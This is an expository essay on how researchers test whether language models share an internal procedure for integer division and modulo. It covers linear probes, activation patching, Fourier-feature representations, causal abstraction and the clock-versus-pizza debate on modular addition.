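# Hidden states, shared algorithms and generalisation in language-model arithmetic

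## The question and the background it needs

Integer division and modulo are the two halves of dividing one whole number by another. Integer division, which programmers write as 47 // 9, returns the quotient: 9 fits into 47 five whole times, so the answer is 5. Modulo, or 47 mod 9, returns what is left over, the remainder, which is 2. For any whole numbers a and b, with b not zero, exactly one pair of whole numbers q and r satisfies

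a = bq + r, with 0 ≤ r < |b|.

In the example, 47 = 9 × 5 + 2. The identity also holds in Python for negative numbers. Python rounds quotients down, so −17 // 5 is −4 and the remainder is 3 (Cafiero, 2025, *Modulo, floor division, and modular arithmetic*).

Because of the identity, either answer is easy to compute from the other. If the quotient is known to be 5, the remainder is 47 − 9 × 5, and if the remainder is known to be 2, the quotient is (47 − 2) / 9. Long division gives both at once.

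Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text to predict the next piece of text, and many of them can answer both kinds of question. Researchers who record a model's internal numbers on the two questions may find them very similar. They might infer that the model runs one procedure, division with remainder, and only reports a different part of the result each time. They might also infer that the model should be able to do other tasks that need this procedure, such as turning 47 hours into days and hours. Whether either inference is justified depends on what these models hold inside and on what the available instruments can detect.

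### What happens inside a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first split their input into tokens, the units of text they read. Models differ in how they split numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), reads every whole number from 0 to 999 as a single token. Gemma 4 12B, the Google model examined in *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026), reads numbers one digit at a time.

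The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma 4 12B has 48 layers, and its vectors have 3,840 entries. The vector that a model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state; papers also use the words "activation" and "residual-stream state" for it. A layer does not overwrite the hidden state. It adds to it:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output.

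Attention moves information between tokens by letting each token read the hidden states of earlier tokens, but not later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the hidden state, then adds its own fixed vector, scaled by that number. Researchers would like to assign a function to every neuron, but *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that a typical neuron fires for unrelated inputs.

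After the last layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token from those scores. Given the prompt "47 mod 9 =", the model must produce its answer from the hidden state at the last token, so researchers examine that state in most experiments on arithmetic.

The numbers 47 and 9 appear earlier in the prompt, so the model has to move them to that position. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, does this for addition. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the two numbers to the last token; the MLPs of layers 14 to 18 compute the sum; later layers turn the sum into an answer. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how little information a model needs to move between tokens. In Llama-3-8B, they let the early layers run and then replaced each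 token's hidden state with an average over many prompts that had the same token in that place, which removes any information the token had gathered about the rest of the prompt. After that, they let only the last token attend to the others, and only for two layers. On problems of the form A + B + C, the reduced model still solved 99.5% of the problems the intact model solves. On divisions with no remainder, it solved 88.7% of them.

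So the operands can reach the last token within a few layers around the middle of the network, and the rest of the computation can happen at that token. If this happens for both 47 // 9 and 47 mod 9, both hidden states will contain 47 and 9 from the middle layers on, whatever the model then does with them. We should therefore expect the two states to be somewhat similar even if the model uses a different procedure for each calculation.

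### Probes, similarity scores and patching

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. The field's simplest tool is the linear probe. Researchers freeze the model, record its hidden states on many prompts, and fit a linear predictor to recover a chosen quantity, such as the quotient, from those states. If the predictor succeeds on prompts it has not seen, the quantity is decodable. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) fitted a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and by layer 19 could predict almost perfectly whether an addition involved a carry.

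A probe can also succeed when the model has learned nothing. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports that remainders relevant to its task were decodable well above chance from a version of the small model Pythia-160M with random weights. When the input digits reveal the remainder, a probe can recover it from them.

A similarity score is a single number that measures how alike the hidden states from two sets of prompts are. The most familiar is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. More elaborate scores, such as representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the pattern of relations among the states in one set with the pattern in the other. Like probes, these scores do not change the model.

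Activation patching replaces a model's hidden state while the model runs. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains it with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers save a hidden state from the Eiffel Tower run, then rerun the Colosseum prompt with the saved state substituted at the same layer. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the saved state carried enough information to cause the change. If the answer is still "Rome", the information that separates the two prompts was somewhere else. To apply the same test to division, researchers can put a state from 83 // 9, whose answer is 9, into a run of 47 // 9 and check whether the answer changes from 5 to 9.

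A single patch tests only one place in a model, so researchers patch or disable many parts in turn to find a circuit, the subset of components that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. Circuits can be small. GPT-J has 448 attention heads, which are units that work in parallel within each attention layer. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that patching 20 of these heads had 83.9% of the effect on addition that patching all 448 had.

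### Numbers as angles

Several of the findings about arithmetic concern Fourier features, a way of storing numbers. A Fourier feature places a number on a circle and stores the sine and cosine of its angle. The circle has a period T, so adding T to a number gives the same point on the circle.

On a circle of period 10, counting to 47 goes round four times and then seven tenths of the way again, so 47 sits at 252 degrees, together with 7, 17 and 57. Its cosine is about −0.31 and its sine about −0.95. On a circle of period 5, 47 goes round nine times and then two fifths of the way, which puts it at 144 degrees, together with 2, 7 and 12. A number's position on a circle of period T encodes only its remainder after division by T, but several circles together can identify the number.

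Kantamneni and Tegmark found that circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, plus a straight line that tracks size, describe the hidden states of numbers fairly well in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers have not settled why a model would keep the small circles when the circle of period 100 already separates all numbers below 100. The interpretability company Goodfire suggests in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that large circles are imprecise, because 16, 17 and 18 lie very close together on the circle of period 100, while the circle of period 2 puts 17 opposite 16 and 18.

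The choice of periods matters a good deal for the pair of questions about 47 and 9. If a model has circles of periods 5 and 10, its representation of 47 already contains 47 mod 5 and 47 mod 10, before any calculation. It contains 47 mod 9 in the same way only if the model has a circle of period 9, and nobody has reported one among the usual periods. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes for every period from 1 to 150 to Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for sums and could reliably recover only 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Finding a remainder on division by 9 therefore probably takes extra computation, and results for mod 2 or mod 10 may be a poor guide to it.

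Even for convenient divisors, the circles may be only part of what the model uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's full hidden state with their circles-and-line approximation of a number and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. For a // 5 it rose by 4.55, against 5.48 with the full state. A general-purpose compression of the same size, built without assuming circles, reached 5.24. For a mod 2 the approximation did as well as the full state (1.11 against 0.98). They concluded that models may use additional structure for tasks other than addition.

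### The inference in five premises

The argument from similar hidden states to success on new tasks has five premises, each building on the ones before it.

1. The hidden states for the two tasks are similar. High scores come cheaply, so the likeness may be no greater than that between any two arithmetic prompts. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), pairs of additions with the same units-digit calculation had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 across the neurons concerned with that digit, but random pairs already scored 0.72. Low scores can mislead as well: *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) found that word problems form a cluster of their own in Gemma-2, apart from bare equations, although both call for arithmetic.

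2. The similarity reflects quantities that the model uses. A hidden state can contain a quantity that has little influence on the answer. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, trained probes on one model's hidden states to predict whether it would answer correctly, and these worked on other models 66% of the time, slightly better than the 62.9% that comes from always guessing the commoner outcome. Removing the directions those probes relied on changed at most 5.5% of answers.

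3. The same components handle these quantities in both tasks. RSA and CKA cannot establish this, because, as Juan and colleagues stress, they give the same score whether two tasks store a number along identical directions or along rotated ones, and a component that reads one set of directions may miss the other. Even a neuron that is active in both tasks may do different work in each. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) looked at neurons that Llama-3-8B shares between division problems in symbols, in words and in code, and only 24.8% of them had exactly the same role in all three, though the roles overlapped considerably from one format to the next.

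4. Therefore the model runs one procedure for both tasks. Several procedures can compute the same function, and shared parts can serve more than one of them. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a narrow pattern, such as a result divisible by 5. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) adds that two prompts can lead to the same next token and still behave differently once the model has to verify or invert what it worked out.

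5. Therefore the model will succeed on unseen related tasks. A procedure may work only on the range of problems from which the model learned it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes extra training that made (a + b) mod 10 highly decodable in Llama-3.2-1B, after which accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits.

A similarity score is direct evidence about premise 1 only. Premises 2 and 3 need interventions such as patching. Premise 5 needs tests on new problems, and examining the model's internals cannot replace those tests.

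Work on months of the year shows that a model can reuse its addition algorithm across tasks without relying on the structure found in its hidden states, and without always answering correctly. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, with the same few neurons it uses for plain addition, and then converting 14 into February. Its hidden states also arrange the months in a circle, but the addition step does not use that circle. When the model got a month wrong, patching its hidden state into a plain addition prompt still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the failure often came later, in the conversion from number to month.

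### Which models the evidence covers

Most of the evidence comes from small transformers trained only on arithmetic and from open-weight models of up to about 32 billion parameters. These models usually answer without writing out their reasoning, a condition that Mamidanna and colleagues call "mental math". Juan and colleagues, for instance, switched off Gemma's thinking mode and asked for only the number. This restriction matters particularly for division, because a model that writes out its reasoning can put the quotient in its text and read it back when it needs the remainder, so the hidden state at the end of the prompt need not contain the quotient. The strongest current models can do this, so findings about direct answers from an 8-billion-parameter model need further tests before they can be applied to those models.

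Some of the models are also weak at arithmetic. On divisions with no remainder and operands up to 100, Mamidanna and colleagues measured 96.6% accuracy for Llama-3-8B, 81.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, 31.3% for GPT-J and 22.0% for Pythia-6.9B. Findings about the internals of one model may also not apply to another. Juan and colleagues isolated the directions through which a model's hidden state controls its answer, then intervened only on the eleven that best matched Fourier features. This recovered 84% of the full effect in Llama-3.1-8B and 23% in Gemma 4 12B.

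## What it would mean for a model to run an algorithm

Premise 4 of the inference is that the model runs one procedure for both integer division and modulo. Different procedures can give identical answers, so testing this premise requires evidence beyond the answers.

### Functions and algorithms

A function pairs every input with an answer. For example, the function a mod b pairs the inputs 1025 and 57 with 56, without specifying how to calculate the answer. An algorithm is a series of steps that produces the answers. Many algorithms can compute the same function, so a model that answers every modulo question correctly could be using any of them.

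The British neuroscientist David Marr gave the classical statement of this distinction in his book *Vision* (1982). He proposed three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level is what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level is how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementational level is the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as nerve cells or transistors. For a language model, test scores are evidence about the computational level. Weights and hidden states are closer to the implementational level, and researchers try to work out the algorithm from them.

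Descriptions at the algorithmic level can be more or less detailed. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a standard method for training neural networks. Adam is one version of it, with its own schedule for adjusting the weights, and its users still have to choose details such as the learning rate. Two programs may therefore run the same algorithm under a coarse description but different algorithms under a finer one.

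### Four ways to find 1025 mod 57

The most familiar procedure finds the quotient, multiplies and subtracts: 1025 // 57 = 17, then 57 × 17 = 969, then 1025 − 969 = 56. A model that works this way must compute 17 and 969 before it answers, so finding the remainder includes all the work of the integer division 1025 // 57. If its quotient is wrong by one, its answer will be wrong by 57. That mistake is easy to make here, because 1025 / 57 is about 17.98, and rounding it up to 18 gives 1025 − 1026 = −1. An error in the multiplication shifts the answer by the same amount, so 959 in place of 969 leads to 66.

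Repeated subtraction computes 1025 % 57 by taking away 57 until the result is below 57: 968, 911, 854 and so on, down to 113 and finally 56. The intermediate quantities are these running totals, which do not include the quotient. To answer 1025 // 57, the model would run the same loop and also count the steps. The two tasks could therefore share nearly all their work even though a probe for the quotient, 17, fails on the modulo prompt. Stopping a step early gives 113 and stopping a step late gives −1. A wrong quotient produces the same errors, so they do not show which procedure the model used. The size of the quotient is more informative, because each extra subtraction is another chance for error and a model that answers directly has a fixed number of layers. Llama-3-8B has 32, so even at one subtraction per layer it could not finish a problem whose quotient is 40.

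A third possibility is rotation on a circle of period 57, where each whole number is about 6.3 degrees further round than the one before. On this circle, 1000 is at position 31 and 25 is at position 25. Adding the two rotations gives position 56, which is the answer. The model would need to have learned where 1000 belongs, but it would not need the quotient. Its intermediate quantities would be angles, so a small error would give a neighbouring position, which for 56 means 55 or 0, and never 113 or −1. Because 56, 113 and 1025 share a position, the circle does not show how many times 57 fits into 1025. Rotation therefore helps with 1025 // 57 only if the model then subtracts 56 from 1025 and divides the result by 57. It also requires a separate circle for every divisor. Finding a circle would not show that the model rotates on it, because Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B has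 a circle of months but still adds months as ordinary numbers.

Finally, a model could combine many approximate rules, each of which raises the scores of the answers that fit some pattern. Three such rules are enough for this example:

- Dividends from 1010 to 1025 leave remainders from 41 to 56 when the divisor is 57.
- Since 57 is a multiple of 3, the answer must leave the same remainder on division by 3 as 1025 does, which is 2.
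- Since 57 is also a multiple of 19, the answer must leave 18 on division by 19, as 1025 does. Only 18, 37 and 56 qualify.

Only 56 fits all three patterns. If the rule about 19 has no effect on this prompt, then 41, 44, 47, 50, 53 and 56 tie, and the model may well answer 53. Wrong answers should therefore fit some of the patterns, and accuracy should vary irregularly from one range of numbers to another. The intermediate quantities are partial facts about the answer and need not include the quotient. Some of this computation would also help with integer division, because a neuron that responds to dividends from 1010 to 1025 could also favour the quotient 17, but the rules about 3 and 19 would not help.

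All four procedures compute the same function, and the identity a = bq + r holds whichever one a model uses. A model that finds the quotient first shares all the work of integer division, while one that rotates may share none. The close mathematical relation between modulo and integer division therefore does not settle whether a model shares work between them. Researchers can compare the errors models make on modulo prompts with those each procedure would produce, but several procedures lead to the same errors, so they also need experiments on the model's internal states.

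### Matching a network to an algorithm

Most such experiments rely on a criterion called causal abstraction. Under this criterion, a network implements an algorithm if swapping parts of the network's internal state changes its answers in the same way that swapping the values of the algorithm's variables would change the algorithm's answers.

The procedure that finds the quotient first gives a quotient of 12 and a remainder of 16 for a second problem, 700 mod 57. If we run it on 1025 mod 57 but replace the quotient, 17, with 12, the result is 1025 − 57 × 12 = 341. To test whether a network uses the quotient, researchers copy the part of the hidden state that they believe holds it from the run on 700 into the run on 1025. An answer of 341 would be strong evidence that the network uses the quotient, because it is not the answer to either problem. An answer of 16 would suggest that the copied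 part already contained the finished answer, or both operands. If the answer is still 56, the copied part probably does not hold a quotient that the network uses.

With modulo, a failed swap is weaker evidence than a successful one. Only a quotient of 17 leaves a remainder from 0 to 56, so swapping in any other quotient gives a number, such as 341, that cannot be a remainder on division by 57. A model that has only seen correct examples may be unable to produce such an answer even if it does compute the quotient.

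The general definition treats both the algorithm and the network as sets of variables, each computed from others. In the quotient-first procedure, the model computes q from a and b, then the product from q and b, then the remainder from a and the product. Call the network L and the algorithm H. The definition requires two translations: τ converts the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω converts an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

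τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

If we intervene on the network, run it and translate the outcome, we must get the same result as if we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task from research on animal and infant cognition. A subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm has one variable for "the first pair matches" and another for "the second pair matches", and compares them. In a small hand-built network, two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁) from the first pair of inputs. Both are zero only when x₁ = x₂, so the two neurons together represent "the first pair matches", although neither does alone.

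Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this neatly. When Geiger and coauthors trained a network on the same task, they could not match any grouping of its neurons to the algorithm. They found a match after rotating the axes of the hidden layer, which means describing the same vectors with a new set of perpendicular directions. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation by adjusting the directions until swaps along a few of them lead to the answers the algorithm would give. The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

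A network can match an algorithm under interventions even if the algorithm's variables don't each have their own part of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation above does not specify where each variable is, so researchers have to impose this as a further condition by assigning each variable its own block of the network. There also isn't always a single correct assignment. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several different mappings can link the same network to the same algorithm.

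### The objection that any network runs any algorithm

Decades ago, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem. They argued that if an object implements a computation whenever some mapping links its states to the computation's states, then nearly any object implements nearly any computation. Many replied that the mapping must also preserve the causal relations between states, as causal abstraction requires.

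Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this requirement is not enough. If researchers may use any reversible mapping, however complicated, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network that meets five conditions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
3. At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
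4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Without the second and third conditions, a network could pass the test for a procedure it doesn't use. Suppose a network finds 1025 mod 57 by rotation and never computes a quotient. Its hidden state on this prompt still differs from its hidden state on every other prompt, so in principle the state identifies the prompt. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then compute the quotient 17 from the state. After a swap, the same mapping can select a hidden state that happens to make the network answer 341. The network then passes the test for the quotient-first procedure, even though only the mapping computed the quotient.

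Sutter and colleagues then showed that researchers can find such mappings in practice. They trained a three-layer network on the task with two pairs and compared simple rotations with flexible mappings, which were themselves neural networks. With rotations, the network's match to the obvious algorithm was much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, but with flexible mappings it was nearly perfect at every layer. Flexible mappings also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

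They obtained similar results with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models read sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single intermediate variable for the order of the names. Flexible mappings scored 100% even on models with random weights, at every size. Rotations, by contrast, came close to 100% on the 410-million-parameter model only after full training, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

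One reply is to allow only rotations and other linear mappings, to which the proof does not apply. This assumes that models store variables linearly, and the swaps do not test that assumption. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers have found such storage in small recurrent networks. Fourier features are consistent with linear storage, because a rotation can isolate the plane in which a circle lies. Sutter and colleagues also found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn some of the task.

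A better reply, in my view the decisive one for arithmetic, concerns new inputs.

The theorem guarantees a mapping only for inputs already in hand, and Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its score was low. Geiger and colleagues base their defence on the same point. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some mapping links to it. But they argue that such a claim explains little unless it helps to predict what the network will do on untried inputs, which a contrived mapping will not do. They add that contrived mappings are very hard to find. On the task with two pairs, this was true of only one of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried, and its scores stayed near 50%.

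For division, researchers could use a linear mapping to look for the quotient on one set of problems, test the swaps on problems with other numbers, and repeat both steps on a copy of the model with random weights. If the swaps work on the new numbers in the trained model but fail in the random copy, there is good reason to say that the model uses the quotient.

### Clock and pizza

Researchers can disagree about whether two networks run the same algorithm, even with a sound test. The best-studied case is modular addition, (a + b) mod p, in small networks trained only on that task.

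In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained such networks with p = 59. Many of the networks placed the numbers on circles, and the paper describes two ways of using a circle to add. Both are easiest to follow on a clock face, where p = 12 and each hour is 30 degrees.

The clock procedure adds angles. To add 10 and 3, it adds 300 and 90 degrees to get 390, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The network stores sines and cosines, so it has to multiply them to add the angles:

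cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

The pizza procedure takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions, which requires only addition. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies inside the circle at 15 degrees. The midpoint of 6 and 7, which also sum to 1, lies in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees. Doubling either angle gives the direction of 1 o'clock, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network can use absolute values to double the angle, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t.

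The two procedures give a candidate answer c different scores. With w = 2πk/p, where k sets how far apart consecutive numbers are on the circle, the scores are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both scores are highest for the correct c, but the pizza score shrinks when a and b are far apart on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint between 2 and 8, so the pizza procedure cannot distinguish the two sums. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings.

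Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in a network whose attention they had fixed to be uniform. It answered 32.8% of problems correctly when they kept only one of its circles, and 91.4% when they kept three. On the isolated circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. A network with ordinary attention still answered every problem correctly with three circles, and its scores depended much less on a − b. Gradually strengthening the attention produced a fairly sharp change from pizza to clock. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained used circles at all, so the two labels did not cover every network.

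Two papers from 2025, by largely the same group, dispute that these are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these networks follow one scheme, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, a number's remainders on division by several numbers, no two of which share a factor greater than 1, determine its remainder on division by their product. For example, if a number leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13, it leaves 10 on division by 91.

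Because 59 is prime, it cannot be split up like this, but circles with different spacings can do a similar job. The circles that Zhong and colleagues found include one with k = 17, where neighbouring numbers differ by 7, and one with k = 3, where they differ by 20. If the answer is 30, neurons tied to the first circle may favour 16, 23, 30, 37 and 44. Neurons tied to the second may favour 10, 11, 30, 49 and 50, so 30 is the only number in both groups.

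McCracken and colleagues also proved how many circles this takes. If a network has m circles with spacings chosen at random, then with probability at least ρ the correct answer leads every other by more than a fraction δ of the top score, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For n = 59, a 90% chance of a lead of one tenth requires five circles. For a modulus a hundred times larger, nine are enough. Earlier studies had found three to seven in trained networks. The team tested transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, and in most of them they could replace the neurons with the waves their theory describes without losing accuracy.

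On this account, clock and pizza could still be two ways of carrying out one algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their list of places to visit differently. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock does not arise in practice. They grouped all the neurons tied to one circle and examined their inputs together. In both kinds of network, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation, and the points formed the disc that the pizza procedure produces. This included a "pizza" network and a "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two kinds were almost indistinguishable by this measure. A network that received its two numbers side by side, without adding them first,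 formed a torus instead. The team counts this as the same family because the torus can be flattened into the disc.

The newer work is more convincing about the geometry because it covers hundreds of networks and reanalyses two of the originals. But the difference Zhong and colleagues measured at the output, in how strongly the two networks' scores depended on a − b, still stands. Whether that difference makes two algorithms or one depends on how finely we describe the steps. Similarly, we can test whether a model runs one procedure for both integer division and modulo only after specifying which steps the two tasks are supposed to share. Small networks trained on a single modulus are also a limited guide to language models, which must handle any divisor in the prompt.

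### Whether a bag of heuristics is an algorithm

Pretrained models may not use a single procedure for arithmetic at all. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, is the main study supporting the idea that they use many approximate rules. The team tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, but not modulo, using short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To locate the parts of each model that do the arithmetic, they used only prompts that the model answered correctly.

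Activation patching on Llama-3-8B identified a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs. When everything outside the circuit was replaced with average values, the circuit retained 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. Patching individual neurons in the middle and late layers then showed that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to compute the answers for any one operation.

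To find out what these neurons do, the team recorded how strongly each one responded to different pairs of operands. Many responded to a recognisable pattern. One neuron, for example, was active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to a single operand and passed information to later layers. An automatic procedure assigned a neuron to a pattern if the prompts that activated it overlapped enough with the prompts that fit the pattern. It classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

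The team tested these labels by switching neurons off. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had a smaller effect on other prompts. We should expect this if several rules contribute to each answer. Switching off neurons for all the patterns that a given prompt fits lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for unrelated patterns. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of these matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at the end of training and at every earlier stage the team tested.

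Prompts that Llama-3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than prompts it got right, so its errors did not come from a shortage of rules. Together, though, the matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support on the prompts it got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor pure memorisation. They use "algorithm" to mean something like column addition, which works for numbers of any size. A bag of heuristics is also an algorithm in the broader sense that Geiger and colleagues use. Its variables record which rules apply, its last step adds up their support for each answer, and the experiments with removed neurons are partial tests of that description. But it has no short description from which we could predict how the model will handle numbers outside the range studied, so the narrower sense is the useful one for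 predicting success on new problems.

The rules may also be pieces of something more orderly. The networks in the clock and pizza studies also combine partial evidence from many neurons, and a researcher who looked at those neurons one at a time might have described them as a bag of heuristics. Researchers found the order by studying all the neurons for one circle together. A neuron in Llama-3-8B that responds to results divisible by 5 could similarly belong to a circle of period 5. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as one part of a larger mixture, and they acknowledge that their categories reflect patterns people easily recognise. They also caution that models that read numbers digit by digit might work differently.

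If a model relies on such a mixture, two operations can share more or less of it. In Llama-3-8B, roughly 45% of the important neurons for each of the four operations were important only for that operation, and the rest were also important for at least one other.

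## What probes can read, and whether the model uses it

Neurons that serve several operations are one sign that a model might reuse a step of division when it answers a modulo question. Researchers could look for the most obvious step, the quotient, by training a linear probe to find the 5 in the hidden states for 47 mod 9. But finding it would establish only half of premise 2, which also requires that the 5 influence the answer. Several groups have tested both halves on the same model and often found the quantity without finding much effect on the answer.

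### Fitting a probe

A linear probe predicts a quantity y from a hidden state h as a weighted sum of the state's entries plus a constant:

ŷ = w · h + b.

Researchers choose w and b to minimise a loss over a set of training prompts, usually the mean squared error with a penalty on large weights:

loss = mean of (y − ŷ)² + λ|w|².

The penalty guards against accidental fits. A hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so without a penalty a probe could exactly fit any set of labels for a few hundred prompts.

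Researchers then score the probe on prompts it has not seen, commonly with R²:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of y).

R² is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that does no better than guessing the average every time, and negative for one that does worse. A high R² can still leave large errors. At 0.96, the typical error is a fifth of the quantity's standard deviation, because √(1 − 0.96) = 0.2. If quotients range from 0 to 999, the probe can miss by dozens, but a model that multiplies back to find the remainder needs the exact quotient.

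For a yes-or-no quantity, such as whether a column of an addition carries, researchers use logistic regression. It turns the weighted sum ŷ into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−ŷ) and minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average over all prompts of −log p when the right answer is yes and −log(1 − p) when it is no. For a digit, the probe computes ten weighted sums, one per digit, and picks the digit with the largest.

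Whether a probe can read a digit can depend on the form of the probe. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, addition problems with two three-digit numbers and probed its hidden states for the first digit of the answer. A single weighted sum of the hidden state's values, rounded to the nearest digit, failed at every layer. Logistic regression reached about 92% accuracy in the last layers, as did a circular probe, which finds a plane in the hidden state and converts the angle in that plane into a digit. The weighted sum probably failed because the digits lie roughly on a circle, where 9 is next to 0. Even if the circle were perfect, the best single weighted sum would return about 3.5 for a 0 and 5.5 for a 9. The same would happen to remainders on a circle, so a low R² for 47 mod 9 would not show that the remainder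 is absent.

### What a probe result has to beat

The quotient rises with the dividend a and falls with the divisor b, so an ordinary regression on a and b, with no network involved, will predict part of its variation. A probe has to do better than that regression.

This comparison is lenient because even an untrained network combines digits in ways that a regression on two numbers cannot. Its random layers mix the tokens into many combinations, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate many functions of the input. Researchers therefore also fit the probe to the same network as it was before training.

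Control labels, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, test how much a probe can learn by itself. Researchers train the same kind of probe on artificial labels and subtract its score from the score with real labels. The difference is the probe's selectivity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took hidden states from written chains of reasoning and trained probes to predict which states would produce the right answer when patched into a run without reasoning. States from early in a chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To check for this, they also trained probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a successful state above a failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Llama 3.1 8B's probes averaged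 0.84 with real labels and 0.55 with shuffled ones, so position explained little of the result.

The test prompts should also contain new numbers. If a probe trains on 47 // 9 and is tested on 47 // 8, it may rely on something it learned about 47 specifically. Keeping some dividends and divisors out of the training set entirely prevents this.

A probe might also find the operands in the hidden state and do the arithmetic itself. Sun and colleagues tested this for sums. At layer 5 of 26 in Gemma, flexible probes recovered each operand digit with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the result did well only in much later layers. If the result probes had been adding the operands, they should have succeeded at layer 5. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the later layers contain partial and noisy information about the result, which the probe refines.

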